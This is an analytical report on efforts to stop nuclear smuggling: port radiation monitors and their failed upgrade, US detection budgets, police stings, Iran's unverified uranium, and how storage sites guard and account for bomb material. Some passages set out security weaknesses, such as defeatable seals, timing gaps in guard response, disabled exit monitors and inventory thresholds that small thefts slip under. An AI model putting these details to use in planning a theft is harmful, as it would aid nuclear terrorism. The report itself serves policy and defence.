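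Their answer is the stronger one when a smuggler takes basic precautions, though it rests on a calculation, not a trial with HEU. The Department of Homeland Security's nuclear detection office dismissed their data as "either dated or incomplete". The tests are limited evidence about portal monitors because there were only two, and the department did not begin installing the monitors until late 2002, after the first container had arrived. The second test is more informative because customs also had an imaging machine and pocket detectors. In both tests, the algorithm and the officers selected the right container out of thousands, but the instrument readings then gave the officers no reason to hold it.

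### The Advanced Spectroscopic Portal

By 2008 the United States had installed more than 800 portal monitors, which could detect radiation but could not distinguish a bomb from naturally radioactive goods such as bananas. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security announced a replacement, the Advanced Spectroscopic Portal, which would identify isotopes in passing lorries by measuring gamma-ray energies. Officers could then clear harmless cargo such as cat litter without a second inspection. The department planned to buy hundreds of the machines, and the hardware alone would cost more than $1 billion.

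The programme had problems almost immediately. In September 2006 GAO alleged that officials had greatly exaggerated what the new monitors could do. Classified trials at the Nevada test site failed to show that the monitors could reliably detect shielded HEU, and software faults stopped them working properly at the port of New York and New Jersey. In 2007 GAO investigated the trials and accused the detection office of using "biased test methods that enhanced the test performance" of the monitors. That October Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff delayed certifying them and halted further production until the department had fixed the problems.

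The most damaging testimony came from Vayl Oxford, who ran the detection office behind the programme. He told a House committee in March 2008 that the new portal had not, on average, significantly outperformed the existing monitors and was no better at finding shielded material. Physics Today notes in the portal's defence that the sources in some tests had heavier shielding than the government's specification required.

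Supporters and critics partly judged the portal by different standards. It was meant to reduce false alarms, and by the arithmetic above, a large reduction would have been valuable even if the portal found no more uranium than the old one. But it was very expensive for that purpose alone, and the department had presented it to Congress as a better defence against a nuclear bomb. By 2012 the department had cancelled the programme without replacing the older monitors. Spectroscopic portals in general have performed poorly in field tests, and few ports use them.

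### The law on scanning every container

While the new portal was failing its tests, Congress passed the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act, which President George W. Bush signed in August 2007. The act required that, by 2012, every sea container bound for the United States go through both a radiation detector and an imaging machine at the foreign port before loading. Scanning abroad is attractive because a bomb that reaches an American harbour could explode there before anyone inspects it. Using both machines also makes sense because the imager can reveal shielding that hides radioactive material from the detector.

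The requirement has never taken effect. Successive secretaries of homeland security have used a power in the law to postpone it two years at a time, and it was still waived when the National Academies committee reported in 2024. The European Union and others strongly opposed it, arguing that it would disrupt trade and raise costs for little gain in security. American officials also had no authority to make foreign ports comply.

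Cost is not a decisive objection to scanning every container, at least at large terminals. The National Academies committee cites a simulation by Bakshi, Flynn and Gans, who used records of more than 900,000 container movements at two of the world's biggest terminals. Pulling selected containers out of the stacks for inspection cost about $110 each, and selecting 5 per cent of American-bound cargo could create a serious backlog. Scanning every container as it arrived at the gate would require a charge of only $15 each, because the lorries were passing through anyway. The committee therefore favours routine scanning by the terminal operators, with automatic clearance for any container that shows neither radiation nor very dense material.

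This scheme works only if few innocent containers hold dense objects. Henderson's count suggests that a manageable number hold objects resembling a bomb's worth of HEU, but too many hold objects resembling smaller pieces. Small ports, and containers that change ships on the way, would be harder to cover. The committee also argues that if a bomb arrived by container, the public would demand that the government enforce the law at once, and ports with no system in place would come to a standstill.

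### Second Line of Defense

The United States had already begun to put detectors in other countries. In 1998 the Department of Energy set up an office called Second Line of Defense, the first line being the guards and locks at nuclear sites. It gave Russia portal monitors, training and maintenance for its border crossings, airports and seaports. After September 2001 the programme spread to other former Soviet states and to Eastern Europe. A branch called the Megaports Initiative, begun in 2003 according to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2012), equipped large foreign seaports to scan containers regardless of destination.

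According to GAO, American agencies had spent about $178 million on detection equipment for 36 countries up to 2005. From 2011 to 2015, this programme alone spent more than $1 billion. By the end of that period it had equipped 575 sites in 53 countries and supplied 96 mobile systems, such as vans and backpacks fitted with detectors. The host countries run the equipment and are supposed to take over its upkeep within three to five years. By 2015 they were paying for nearly four fifths of the fixed sites.

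GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2016) contains the best public evidence of results. The auditors visited Azerbaijan, Bulgaria and Georgia, where officials credited the American equipment with several interdictions, some of them involving HEU. One of the three countries had handled 21 smuggling cases in ten years and obtained more than 50 convictions. Some respondents in *Combating nuclear smuggling?* also listed fissile material among the causes of alarms at their ports, but the researchers could not get details.

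These reports show that the equipment can contribute to seizures of HEU, but not how often it does. The officials who praised the detectors had received them as a gift, the auditors had chosen the three countries partly because they lie near known smuggling routes, and nobody can count the shipments that got through. GAO complained that the programme could not measure its progress. The programme counted the detectors it installed but had few goals for outcomes, and it risked adding equipment "past the point of diminishing returns".

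Political events also undid some of the work. About 45 per cent of the sites were in Russia, which ended most nuclear security cooperation with the United States in December 2014. Fighting in eastern Ukraine destroyed 29 portal monitors. In January 2015 the department renamed the programme Nuclear Smuggling Detection and Deterrence, and it planned to put monitors at another 100 sites in the countries around Russia.

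### Budgets and responsibilities in 2025 and 2026

The agency in charge of this work inside the United States no longer exists. The Department of Homeland Security's detection office became part of a larger Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which had a budget of $409 million in fiscal year 2025. The Trump administration proposed abolishing the larger office, and Congress did so in the department's 2026 funding law, enacted in April 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) lists where the office's work went.

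| New home | Work transferred | 2026 funding ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and Border Protection | Portal monitors and other detectors | 42 |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | Radiation detection in cities, training, biological defence, operational support | 217 |
| Office of the Secretary | Risk analysis, planning of the detection network, disease surveillance | 57 |
| Science and Technology Directorate | Research and forensics | 54 |
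| Coast Guard, Transportation Security Administration, Secret Service | Portable detectors | 4 |

These sums add up to $374 million, about 9 per cent less than the old office received. A good part of the money is for biological threats, and only about a tenth of the total goes to radiation detectors at the border. For 2027, the administration wants to put planning and analysis in a new office inside the department's cybersecurity agency. CT Strategies, a border-management consultancy, reports that the 2027 request includes $21 million for a limited number of portal monitors but no money to buy imaging scanners, which received record funding in 2025.

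*The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, written for The Hill by the official who led the office from 2023 to 2025, argues against closing it. Coyle (2026), commenting on the new law in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, thinks it makes sense for customs to own the portal monitors its officers use, but worries that the civil service coordinator who replaced an assistant secretary will have less influence in the department. Before the closure, the National Academies committee had already complained that no single agency led American detection and interdiction efforts.

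The overseas programme continues but will probably have less money. Congress gave Nuclear Smuggling Detection and Deterrence $181.3 million in both 2025 and 2026, and the administration has requested $136.5 million for 2027, about a quarter less. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* attributes the drop to timing, since Congress provided more than the department requested for 2026 and the surplus will fund projects in 2027. But the reduction looks lasting, because the department projects a budget of only $147.7 million by 2031.

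Funding for the department's programme to protect nuclear material at foreign sites would also fall, from $86 million in 2026 to $61 million in 2027. Another $181 million in 2026 went to converting reactors away from HEU and removing unwanted material, although part of that now goes toward producing fuel for new American reactors. By mid-July 2026 the House appropriations committee had approved a spending bill for the nuclear security agency, but its Senate counterpart had not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

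### Routes around the checkpoints

All this equipment covers official crossings, which a smuggler can avoid. One or two people could carry enough HEU for a bomb across a remote stretch of border or land it from a small boat. The National Academies committee thinks terrorists might prefer these routes because they would keep the material in their own hands. Oxford similarly told Congress in 2008 that he doubted a group would entrust its only bomb to a shipping line. He considered small aircraft, pleasure boats and land borders away from official crossings more likely. In 2024, the committee found that American detection efforts were still almost entirely at official ports of entry.

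The shipping system has gaps as well. The ports that scanned less than a fifth of their cargo were mostly small, and only half the respondents said their port scanned containers moving from one ship to another. Containers at sea are practically out of reach. Ships carry them in stacks ten or more deep, with about half a metre between the stacks, so a boarding party has to bring the ship into a port with a crane before it can open the right container.

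A detector at a checkpoint may still be useful if it pushes smugglers onto slower or riskier routes, where they may need local guides. Game theorists have tried to quantify this benefit, which depends on how freely smugglers can choose their routes. Fixed monitors cannot cover a whole frontier, so the overseas programme has turned to mobile detectors for police and border patrols. According to the Department of Energy, equipping these patrols costs about 20 per cent as much as portal monitors.

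After more than 25 years of installing portal monitors abroad, the department now gives priority to working with investigators, mainly because of its record of where seizures happen. It credits the programme's partners with intercepting dozens of radioactive sources and hundreds of kilograms of nuclear material of unspecified grade. It reports that most interdictions occur away from official border points, in targeted operations and police investigations. These figures partly reflect where the police were already looking, and they cannot include smugglers whom the portals deterred.

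## Interdiction by police, intelligence and theft warnings

Smugglers who avoid official crossings may still run into an informant, an undercover officer or a police patrol. These officers often carry detectors, but they first need to know whom or what to search. Bunn (2017), in *Next steps to prevent nuclear and radiological terrorism*, a briefing for the US Congress, ranks national police and intelligence teams above radiation detectors for catching nuclear smugglers. He wants these teams to look for cases actively, because most of the existing effort consisted of waiting for leads.

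### Material that is already loose

Better guards cannot recover material that thieves have already taken. In early 2006 Georgia seized stolen uranium enriched to 89 per cent, just short of the usual weapon grade. Bunn cites the seizure as evidence that nuclear theft was still going on. But the theft may have happened years before the seizure, and any locks the site fitted in between would have come too late to prevent it.

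Nobody knows how much more nuclear material is in private hands. By the time Bunn wrote about the Georgian seizure, states had confirmed about 17 seizures of stolen HEU or separated plutonium to the IAEA. Other thefts had certainly happened, because the thieves had confessed and courts had convicted them, but the states concerned had not confirmed these thefts. American intelligence agencies judged that still other thefts had gone undetected.

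Those undetected thefts are plausible because sites have often failed to notice a loss. Bunn's 2017 briefing counts about 20 well-documented thefts, all apparently by insiders or with an insider's help. Many involved bulk material, such as powder, and the site did not know any was missing until police seized it.

Some countries that hold nuclear material also refuse outside help. Russia ended most nuclear security cooperation with the United States in 2014, and Iran has kept inspectors away from its enriched uranium since 2025. Foreign governments cannot improve security at such sites, so they need some other way to learn that material has left.

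### Informants, surveillance and lucky arrests

Informants have to be close enough to a plot to hear about it. A thief with uranium to sell usually needs someone to carry it, store it or find a buyer, and any of these people might inform on the thief. Bunn suggests encouraging the "semi-feudal chieftains" who control some of the world's most dangerous borders to report nuclear shipments. They know their own routes far better than a foreign intelligence service does, but they would have to value that service's goodwill more than the smuggler's fee.

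Police can also watch criminals who already smuggle other goods. Bunn's briefing describes heroin networks in Ozersk and Snezhinsk, two closed cities in Russia's nuclear weapons complex. Officers investigating these networks might also find stolen nuclear material. But Bunn also asks whether nuclear thieves could use a gang without telling its members what they were carrying, in which case an informant in the gang would not know to report it.

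Corruption is another weakness. In 2006 Russia dismissed Major General Sergey Shlyapuzhnikov for helping to organise smuggling into and out of the country's closed territories, which include the nuclear cities. He was deputy head of the interior ministry department responsible for law and order there. Bunn does not connect him with nuclear material, but a tip-off to a corrupt office could warn the smugglers.

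Police have fewer leads on a small group that has arranged its own supply, but intelligence services can look for its attempts to meet other needs, especially technical help. Levi (2006) suggested in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee (*Prepared Statement of Michael A. Levi*) that intelligence officers pose as nuclear scientists to find out how terrorists might recruit experts. According to Bunn, a dedicated American team set up after September 2001 uncovered several nuclear, biological and chemical plots, but by 2017 the effort was small and mostly reactive.

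Officers may also catch a nuclear smuggler while looking for something else. Levi estimated in 2006 that a person crossing the southern border of the United States illegally had less than an even chance of success on any one attempt. Border officers often released the people they caught, who could then try again. With even odds on each attempt, someone with four attempts would get across about 94 per cent of the time. If officers searched everyone they caught and checked them with a portable detector, they could avoid releasing a smuggler carrying nuclear material, who might then get only one attempt.

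### Undercover buyers and sellers

In a sting, an undercover officer poses as a buyer to draw out people who hold nuclear material, or as a seller to find groups that want it. An undercover buyer needs a believable identity, money to show and a way to test the material. The officer also has to decide when to make the arrest. A seller may bring only a sample and keep the rest elsewhere, so an early arrest can prevent police from finding the main stock and the insider who stole it, but waiting gives the seller time to find another buyer.

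Stings work best against sellers who have no buyer. A thief who steals for a customer he already trusts has no reason to answer a stranger's offer. A terrorist group with its own contact inside a nuclear site will not need to buy from strangers, who might be undercover officers.

Undercover buyers may also create the market they are investigating. If an officer spreads word that a rich client will pay a million dollars for uranium, an employee with access to a store has a new reason to steal some, and swindlers have a reason to offer worthless metal. If many apparent buyers are police officers, the amount of trade is also a poor measure of how many terrorists want a bomb.

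This objection is serious when officers approach people who have access to nuclear material but have not taken any, especially at a site that would not notice a small theft. It is much weaker when a seller is already looking for a customer, because that uranium is loose whether or not the officer buys it. Police can reduce the danger by letting the seller make the first offer and never ordering more than he says he has, but news of a large payment may still tempt someone else.

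The latest Georgian case shows how little an arrest may reveal about the market. According to Reuters' *Georgia arrests man over attempted $700,000 uranium sale* (2026), the country's security service announced in October that it had detained a man who planned to sell uranium-238 to a foreign national. The service's footage showed officers testing two small containers in the boot of a car with a hand-held detector. Reuters does not identify the buyer or explain how officers found the seller, so it is unclear whether a sting prompted the offer. In February, Georgia had detained two people who tried to buy uranium and another radioactive material. Uranium-238 cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction on its own, but investigators still have reason to pursue such sales because they often cannot tell what a seller has until they test it.

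Bunn argues that stings are useful even when they find nothing, because if a skilled team spent a long time trying to buy HEU or plutonium and failed, terrorists would probably fail too. He calls this the "Armageddon Test". The team's failure is more reassuring if it was likely to find a real seller. Suppose analysts think there is a 20 per cent chance that someone is offering HEU. Failure by a team with a 50 per cent chance of finding such a seller lowers that estimate only to about 11 per cent, while failure by a team with a 90 per cent chance lowers it to about 2 per cent. The test could miss a seller who shares a terrorist group's beliefs, because he might deal only with that group.

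### From a site alarm to a surge of searches

A storage site that discovers a theft can give the police a warning that does not depend on informants. Levi thinks such a warning may be the most powerful intelligence detection systems could use. He proposed that a theft alarm trigger a surge of searches, with far more officers and detectors than a country could afford to deploy every day.

The warning first has to reach the searchers. Levi wanted the United States to seek agreements requiring foreign sites that received its help to report thefts promptly, and then to negotiate similar arrangements for other sites. He also recommended stockpiling detectors, which are fairly cheap to store because most of the cost of a detection system is the labour to run it. Levi expected that after a theft the public would accept scanning beams too hazardous for routine use, but engineers would need to have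 developed the machines beforehand.

A warning helps because it lets officers spend more time on fewer targets. In the relation given earlier for passive detectors, *k* rises with the square root of the counting time, so measuring a lorry for twenty minutes instead of five seconds makes *k* about 15 times as high. The real gain would be smaller because innocent loads vary, and heavy shielding could still hide HEU. But officers with a short list can open the cargo. If unpacking a container takes about 15 working hours, 300 officers could unpack 1,000 containers in a 50-hour week.

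Delay quickly erodes this advantage. A thief driving at 50 km an hour could be anywhere within 50 km of the site after one hour and within 500 km after ten, so the area to search grows a hundredfold, from about 8,000 to nearly 800,000 square kilometres.

The overall chance of catching the thief therefore depends partly on the site. If *d* is the chance that the site raises the alarm in time, *a* the chance of success during a surge and *b* the chance without a warning, then

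*P* = *d* × *a* + (1 − *d*) × *b*

Suppose a police surge after a theft warning catches 40 per cent of thieves and ordinary police work catches 5 per cent. If the site notices a fifth of thefts in time, the overall chance of catching a thief is 12 per cent. If it notices four fifths, the chance rises to 33 per cent, even though the police are no better at searching. Spending on alarms and inventories can therefore improve interdiction as well as prevent thefts.

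The proposal does not address thefts that a site never notices. Bunn reported in 2017 that Russian rules did not require accounting systems to track the trends that would expose a slow theft of small amounts. A government may also prefer to hide an embarrassing loss, and Levi's agreements would be hardest to reach with states that reject cooperation. False alarms are also a problem, because an accounting error can look like a theft and every surge takes thousands of hours of labour. A thief could also bury the material and wait for the search to end.

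Levi therefore also wanted other triggers. If police caught terrorists trying to bribe a detector operator, for example, that could justify a surge even if no site had reported a loss. Tips from informants can serve the same purpose. The National Academies committee warns that a shielded radioactive device hidden by terrorists in a trusted company's container would be very difficult to find without an intelligence tip.

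Searchers need legal authority as well as information. Some 107 countries have endorsed the Proliferation Security Initiative, a 2003 set of principles for stopping shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related goods. To search a ship at sea, these countries still need consent from the state that registered it, or another permission such as the owner's. They must also consider who will pay if the search delays the cargo.

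### Iran's uncounted uranium

A theft warning is least likely to come from a country that has stopped reporting on its material. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to its board in June, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of it. A year later, the agency could not give the stockpile's size, composition or location.

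The agency did know that, before the attacks, Iran had kept some of the uranium, enriched up to 20 and 60 per cent, in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In February 2026 it told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. Such images cannot show what the vehicles carried away. The agency asked to check the inventory, but Iran did not let the inspectors in.

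The inspectors had made no progress by November. The Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) that Iran would not discuss monitoring while the United States was threatening to attack it. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that in the previous quarter the agency had inspected only the Bushehr power plant, which runs on low-enriched fuel.

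On 5 December, CIA director John Ratcliffe said that the United States knew where the enriched uranium was, according to i24NEWS's *CIA chief* (2026). He may well be right, but outsiders cannot check. Even if the United States knows which tunnel holds the stockpile, it may not know exactly how much is there, so someone could remove a few kilograms unnoticed. The United States had also recently offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, which suggests that it still had questions.

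These reports contain no evidence that anyone has stolen the uranium. Iran may still have all of it under close guard. But if an insider took some, inspectors would not see the loss in the accounts, and Iran might not announce it. Other governments would have to learn of the theft from an informant, an intercepted message or an offer to sell.

### Why seizure counts cannot give a catch rate

Seizures are some of the best public evidence about nuclear smuggling, but they cannot show what share of it the police stop. If thieves take material *N* times and the authorities catch a fraction *p* of the thefts, the number of seizures is *p* × *N*. Outsiders see only this product, so twenty seizures could mean 25 thefts with 80 per cent caught, or 400 thefts with 5 per cent caught.

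Changes in seizures over time are just as ambiguous. When Bunn briefed Congress in 2017, the most recent seizure of stolen HEU or plutonium that he listed was in Moldova in 2011. Tighter security at nuclear sites could explain the gap, but so could less active policing. A sudden rise in seizures could likewise come from more thefts or from more stings.

The thieves police catch are also unlikely to be typical. Amateurs who try to sell uranium to strangers are easier to find than a disciplined group that already has a buyer, so the record may make nuclear thieves look less competent than they are. Counts that include cases like the Georgian uranium-238 case exaggerate the trade in bomb material.

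Statisticians can sometimes estimate a hidden total by comparing two independent lists. Suppose that site inventories revealed 10 thefts, police investigations revealed 20, and 5 thefts were on both lists. The inventories would have found a quarter of the thefts known to the police. If they found the same share of all thefts, the total would be about 40. The method fails for real nuclear thefts because sites often noticed nothing before the seizure, and governments keep many of their records secret. Levi's surge would make the calculation harder still, because each site alarm would send the police to look for that theft, and the lists would no longer be independent.

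Test shipments avoid the problem because the testers know how many they sent. The two shipments of depleted uranium ABC News sent to American ports were a small test of this kind. Police could run larger trials with harmless substitutes, but the results would apply only to the routes and methods they tried.

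## How a storage site protects and accounts for its material

The managers of a nuclear site have an advantage over police and border officers because they know what material they hold, where it is and who may go near it. They protect it through material protection, control and accounting. Guards and barriers keep thieves out, access rules limit what staff can do with the material, and inventory measurements reveal losses.

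US rules require civilian sites with large amounts of bomb material, such as highly enriched uranium (HEU), to store it in roughly this layout: a vault inside a locked building inside a fenced yard. *Physical Protection Requirements at Fixed Sites*, from the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires at least three physical barriers between an outsider and the material. The edge of the site must have two separate barriers with an alarm system between them.

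### Detection, delay and response

Sensors at the fence, the doors and the vault send alarms to a control room, where an operator uses cameras to find the cause. The IAEA's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems for Nuclear Material* (2021) counts detection as complete only when someone has assessed the alarm.

That last step failed at Y-12, a weapons complex in Tennessee, in 2012. An 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences, set off several alarms and reached the wall of a building that held enough HEU for thousands of weapons. According to Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), a new alarm system had been giving ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking them had not worked for months. Guards inside the building heard hammering and assumed it was construction.

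Barriers slow the thieves down while the guards travel. The guards can stop a theft only if

time the thieves still need after the first alarm > time the guards need to assess it and arrive

Delay before the first alarm does not help. If a thick wall has no sensor, thieves can spend all night cutting through it.

In the invented example below, thieves need 17 minutes to get from the fence to the vault and back out with the uranium. The guards need 10 minutes to assess an alarm and reach the thieves.

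| Position of sensor | What the thieves still have to do | Minutes they still need | Chance that the sensor detects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | Cross the yard (2 minutes), then everything below | 17 | 70% |
| Building door | Break in (3 minutes), then everything below | 15 | 80% |
| Vault door | Break in (8 minutes), then everything below | 12 | 90% |
| Inside the vault | Load the uranium (2 minutes) and leave (2 minutes) | 4 | 99% |

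The sensor inside the vault is the most reliable, but its alarm comes six minutes too late. The vault door is the last place where an alarm still gives the guards enough time, which the IAEA calls the critical detection point. The thieves reach the uranium and escape only if they get past all three earlier sensors unnoticed, so the chance that the guards interrupt them is

1 − (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 99.4%

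If the guards took 14 minutes, the alarm at the vault door would also come too late, and the chance would fall to 94 per cent. At 16 minutes, only the fence sensor would give enough warning, and the chance would fall to 70 per cent. The guards must also defeat the thieves once they reach them. If they win four fights in five, the ten-minute response stops about 80 per cent of attempts.

Thieves can choose their path, so analysts repeat the calculation for every route and judge the site by the worst one. Suppose the vault has a strong door but a thin wall that can be cut in 30 seconds. The theft then takes nine and a half minutes, and the guards arrive too late even if the fence sensor works perfectly. Bunn (2018), in *Cultures of nuclear security*, describes a 1973 American audit in which it took 30 seconds to cut with tin snips through a wall protecting HEU.

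Barriers close to the material are harder to bypass than a distant fence. At Mayak, a Russian plutonium site, the US Department of Energy placed interlocking one-ton concrete blocks over trenches full of plutonium containers, according to a 2001 GAO report.

The percentages in such calculations are less certain than they look. Multiplying them assumes that the sensors fail independently, but thieves might cut the power to all of them or bribe the operator who watches the screens. Estimates of how well guards fight come largely from exercises and simulations, and exercises can mislead. In 2004 the Department of Energy's inspector general found that the security contractor at Y-12 had cheated on such exercises for years. According to Bunn and Sagan, managers told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the mock attackers would target. Several participants said that the defenders had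 also disabled the sensors in their laser-tag gear, so the system never scored them as shot. The contractor received ratings of "outstanding" and $2.2 million in bonuses.

### Control over people with access

Fences and alarms do little to stop an employee who is allowed into the vault, so sites limit what any one person can do there. Under American rules, only people whose work requires access to the material may enter, and at least two must be present. One person then cannot take uranium unless the other is distracted, frightened or involved in the theft.

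The same principle applies to other tasks, such as repairing an alarm, which two people must do together. Two people must also check and seal each drum of contaminated waste, and neither may have access to the areas where staff process or store nuclear material. Otherwise a technician could hide uranium in a drum and then certify that it contained only waste.

Seals help staff see whether anyone has opened a container since they last measured its contents. If the seal is intact and its number matches the records, they need not weigh everything again. But seals are weaker than many managers believe. Bunn and Sagan cite a study in which testers defeated all 120 types of seal without the usual inspection detecting it, using only materials from a hardware shop and taking about five minutes on average. A thief would still have to work unobserved for those few minutes, so a site should combine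 seals with cameras and the two-person rule.

A case in Belgium shows how much damage one person acting alone can do. In August 2014 a person with access to the Doel-4 power reactor opened a locked valve and drained the lubricant from the turbine, causing $100–200 million in damage. Investigators had not identified the culprit when Bunn described the case in 2017. Belgium responded by tightening access, installing more cameras and applying the two-person rule more widely.

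### What an inventory can reveal

Accounting compares what the records say should be on site with what staff measure there. The gap is called the inventory difference, or material unaccounted for:

inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 1,000 kg of HEU, receives 5,000 kg and ships 4,900 kg should have 1,100 kg left. If staff measure 1,070 kg, the difference is 30 kg. A thief may have taken that material, or it may be stuck in pipes and filters. The difference may also come from a clerical mistake or small errors in thousands of measurements.

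Staff can count sealed fuel elements or weapon components and check their serial numbers, so one missing item is obvious. Powders and liquids are much harder to track. If a plant processes 5,000 kg a year and measures it with 1 per cent uncertainty, the total is uncertain by 50 kg, twice the 25 kg planning figure for a bomb.

The chance of noticing a theft of that size is low. If the 50 kg is one standard deviation, the typical size of the random error, and managers investigate any apparent loss above 100 kg, they would have about a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year without theft. A theft of 25 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only to about 7 per cent. To catch such a theft 95 per cent of the time with no more false alarms, the plant would have to reduce its measurement uncertainty to about 7 kg, or 0.14 per cent.

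More frequent inventories help detect sudden thefts. In one month the same plant processes about 417 kg, with an uncertainty of roughly 4 kg, so the loss of 25 kg at once would stand out. A theft of 2 kg a month could still go unnoticed because it is smaller than the uncertainty. Managers might see the trend by adding up the monthly differences, because random errors partly cancel. But an instrument with a constant bias makes the same error every month, which can look just like a slow theft.

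Inventory differences can be large. In 2005 the accounts for Sellafield, Britain's main reprocessing site, showed 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, more than three times the amount the IAEA assumes is enough for a bomb. British officials attributed this to the accounting and said no plutonium was missing. They were probably right, but accounts alone cannot rule out theft. That also takes evidence from guards' reports, camera recordings and exit searches.

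### Why it is easier to search people at one exit

A site can search for HEU under much better conditions than a port can. A person in a doorway may be half a metre from the detector, while the middle of a container may be two metres away. By the inverse-square relation given earlier, the shorter distance alone makes the signal 16 times as strong. The radiation also doesn't have to pass through tonnes of cargo, and guards can make the person stand still until the measurement is complete.

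The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American civilian sites, states in *Special Nuclear Material Doorway Monitors* (2015) that a properly installed monitor can reliably detect grams of nuclear material or less. The guide sets a target false-alarm rate of less than 0.1 per cent. At that limit, 300 employees each leaving the area twice a day would set off about three false alarms in a working week. Guards can ask the person to walk through again and, if the alarm repeats, search them with a hand-held detector. The commission reviewed the guide in 2025 and found no issues, according to its list of such documents.

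Shielding is also more suspicious at a vault door than in a shipping container. Lorries carry engines and machine parts every day, but a technician going home has no reason to carry a lead-lined box. The American rules require two separate searches of each person who leaves, one of which can be a walk through a metal detector. The NRC recommends setting the detector to react to the amount of metal a thief would need to carry on each trip to remove a dangerous quantity before the next inventory revealed the loss. Better accounting therefore makes the exit search easier, because a thief has less time and has to carry more on each trip.

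Stealing material in small amounts gives guards more chances to catch the thief. An employee who removed 50 g of uranium at a time would need 500 trips to take 25 kg. Even if each search had only a 1 per cent chance of finding the uranium, the employee would have less than a 1 per cent chance of completing all 500 trips without being caught.

This calculation fails if staff know when the search isn't working. In the mid-2000s, Bunn visited a Russian institute where people leaving the vault had to pass through an American radiation monitor and a less sensitive Russian one. Every Thursday, radioactive gas from the building next door set off the American monitor, so the staff switched it off. Any employee could have carried out every theft on a Thursday.

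Monitors can also perform worse than their makers expect. A security expert from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told Bunn that one manufacturer had given him a radioactive sample, confident that its monitor would detect the material. The expert carried the sample through undetected three times out of five.

The American rules require guards to search vehicles, tools, packages and rubbish leaving a building, and require alarms on emergency exits. Even with all of these to cover, there are far fewer routes out of the building than a smuggler can choose from once the material is outside.

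### Insiders

An insider is someone with authorised access who steals material or helps others steal it. Insiders are the main reason site security fails, and they apparently had a part in all the known thefts.

In the vault example, an insider could pass through the fence, the building door and the vault door without setting off an alarm. The IAEA identifies three advantages insiders have: access to the material, authority over other staff and knowledge of the security system. A supervisor might order a guard not to search a car. An employee who never touches the uranium could still tell an armed gang which camera is broken.

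In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a trusted employee who had worked for many years at the Luch plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole 1.5 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. It was one of the first well-documented thefts. He would probably have passed a background check when he was hired. Such checks also miss people who change later, such as a contractor at Doel-4 who passed his security review in 2009 and left in 2012 to fight for terrorists in Syria.

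Loyal employees may act under threat, so requiring two people to open a vault does not always protect it. In 2004 robbers in Northern Ireland took the families of two bank officials hostage, forced the officials to open a vault that neither could open alone, and escaped with £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one of the officials of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

Many security planners consider only one insider at a time. In a survey of experts from most of the countries with HEU or separated plutonium, the majority rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, but none said the same of a group. Bunn and Sagan disagree. They cite a group of employees who tried to steal 18.5 kg of HEU from one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons sites in 1998. They also cite a database of crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites, in which about a tenth of the crimes involved several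 insiders. Guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts, so hiring more guards can add potential thieves.

Colleagues often see warning signs and do nothing. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and had unescorted access to parts of them. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of those union members did. Yemen arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

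The best-documented case is that of Major Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. He had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and superiors for years, yet his superiors gave him good reviews. Removing an officer took a lot of paperwork, the Army was short of psychiatrists, and his superiors knew he would soon move to another base. FBI-led teams in San Diego and Washington both knew about his emails to a suspected terrorist, but each believed the other was monitoring the emails.

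Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders, in which 97 per cent of the saboteurs had worried colleagues or supervisors beforehand. The figure does not show how many harmless employees had also worried someone. If 5 per cent of a site's 2,000 employees behave worryingly in a given year, and one of those 100 is planning a theft, the other 99 are innocent. Early reports should therefore lead to a conversation or a temporary limit on access. If they usually led to dismissal, employees would be even less willing to report a colleague.

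Some countermeasures work without identifying the thief in advance:

- Managers can change who works with whom at random, so that two conspirators seldom enter the vault together.
- Guards can undergo the same exit searches as everyone else, with people from another team carrying them out.
- Testers can play the part of a small group of insiders and look for ways to steal material. Bunn and Sagan want sites to reward staff who find weaknesses.
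- Managers can deal with complaints and bullying. In the sabotage study, 92 per cent of cases followed an event such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute at work.
- Sites can drop pointless security rules, because people who routinely ignore those may start to ignore the important ones.

Each of these measures has limits. Two conspirators can wait until random pairing puts them together, and realistic tests can endanger the testers. Bunn and Sagan chose cases of failure, many from outside the nuclear industry, so they don't measure how often nuclear staff ignore warnings or attempt thefts. The cases are still good evidence that screening alone is not enough, and that sites need searches, seals and inventories even where managers trust everyone.

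### Removing the need to guard

Removing all the fissile material from a building ends the risk of losing any there, while good guarding depends on wages, maintenance and attention for as long as the material remains. Removal is also easier to verify. Bunn argues that a useful nuclear security commitment should reduce the danger significantly and produce progress that others can count and confirm. Removing material is the only measure he finds that can meet all these tests.

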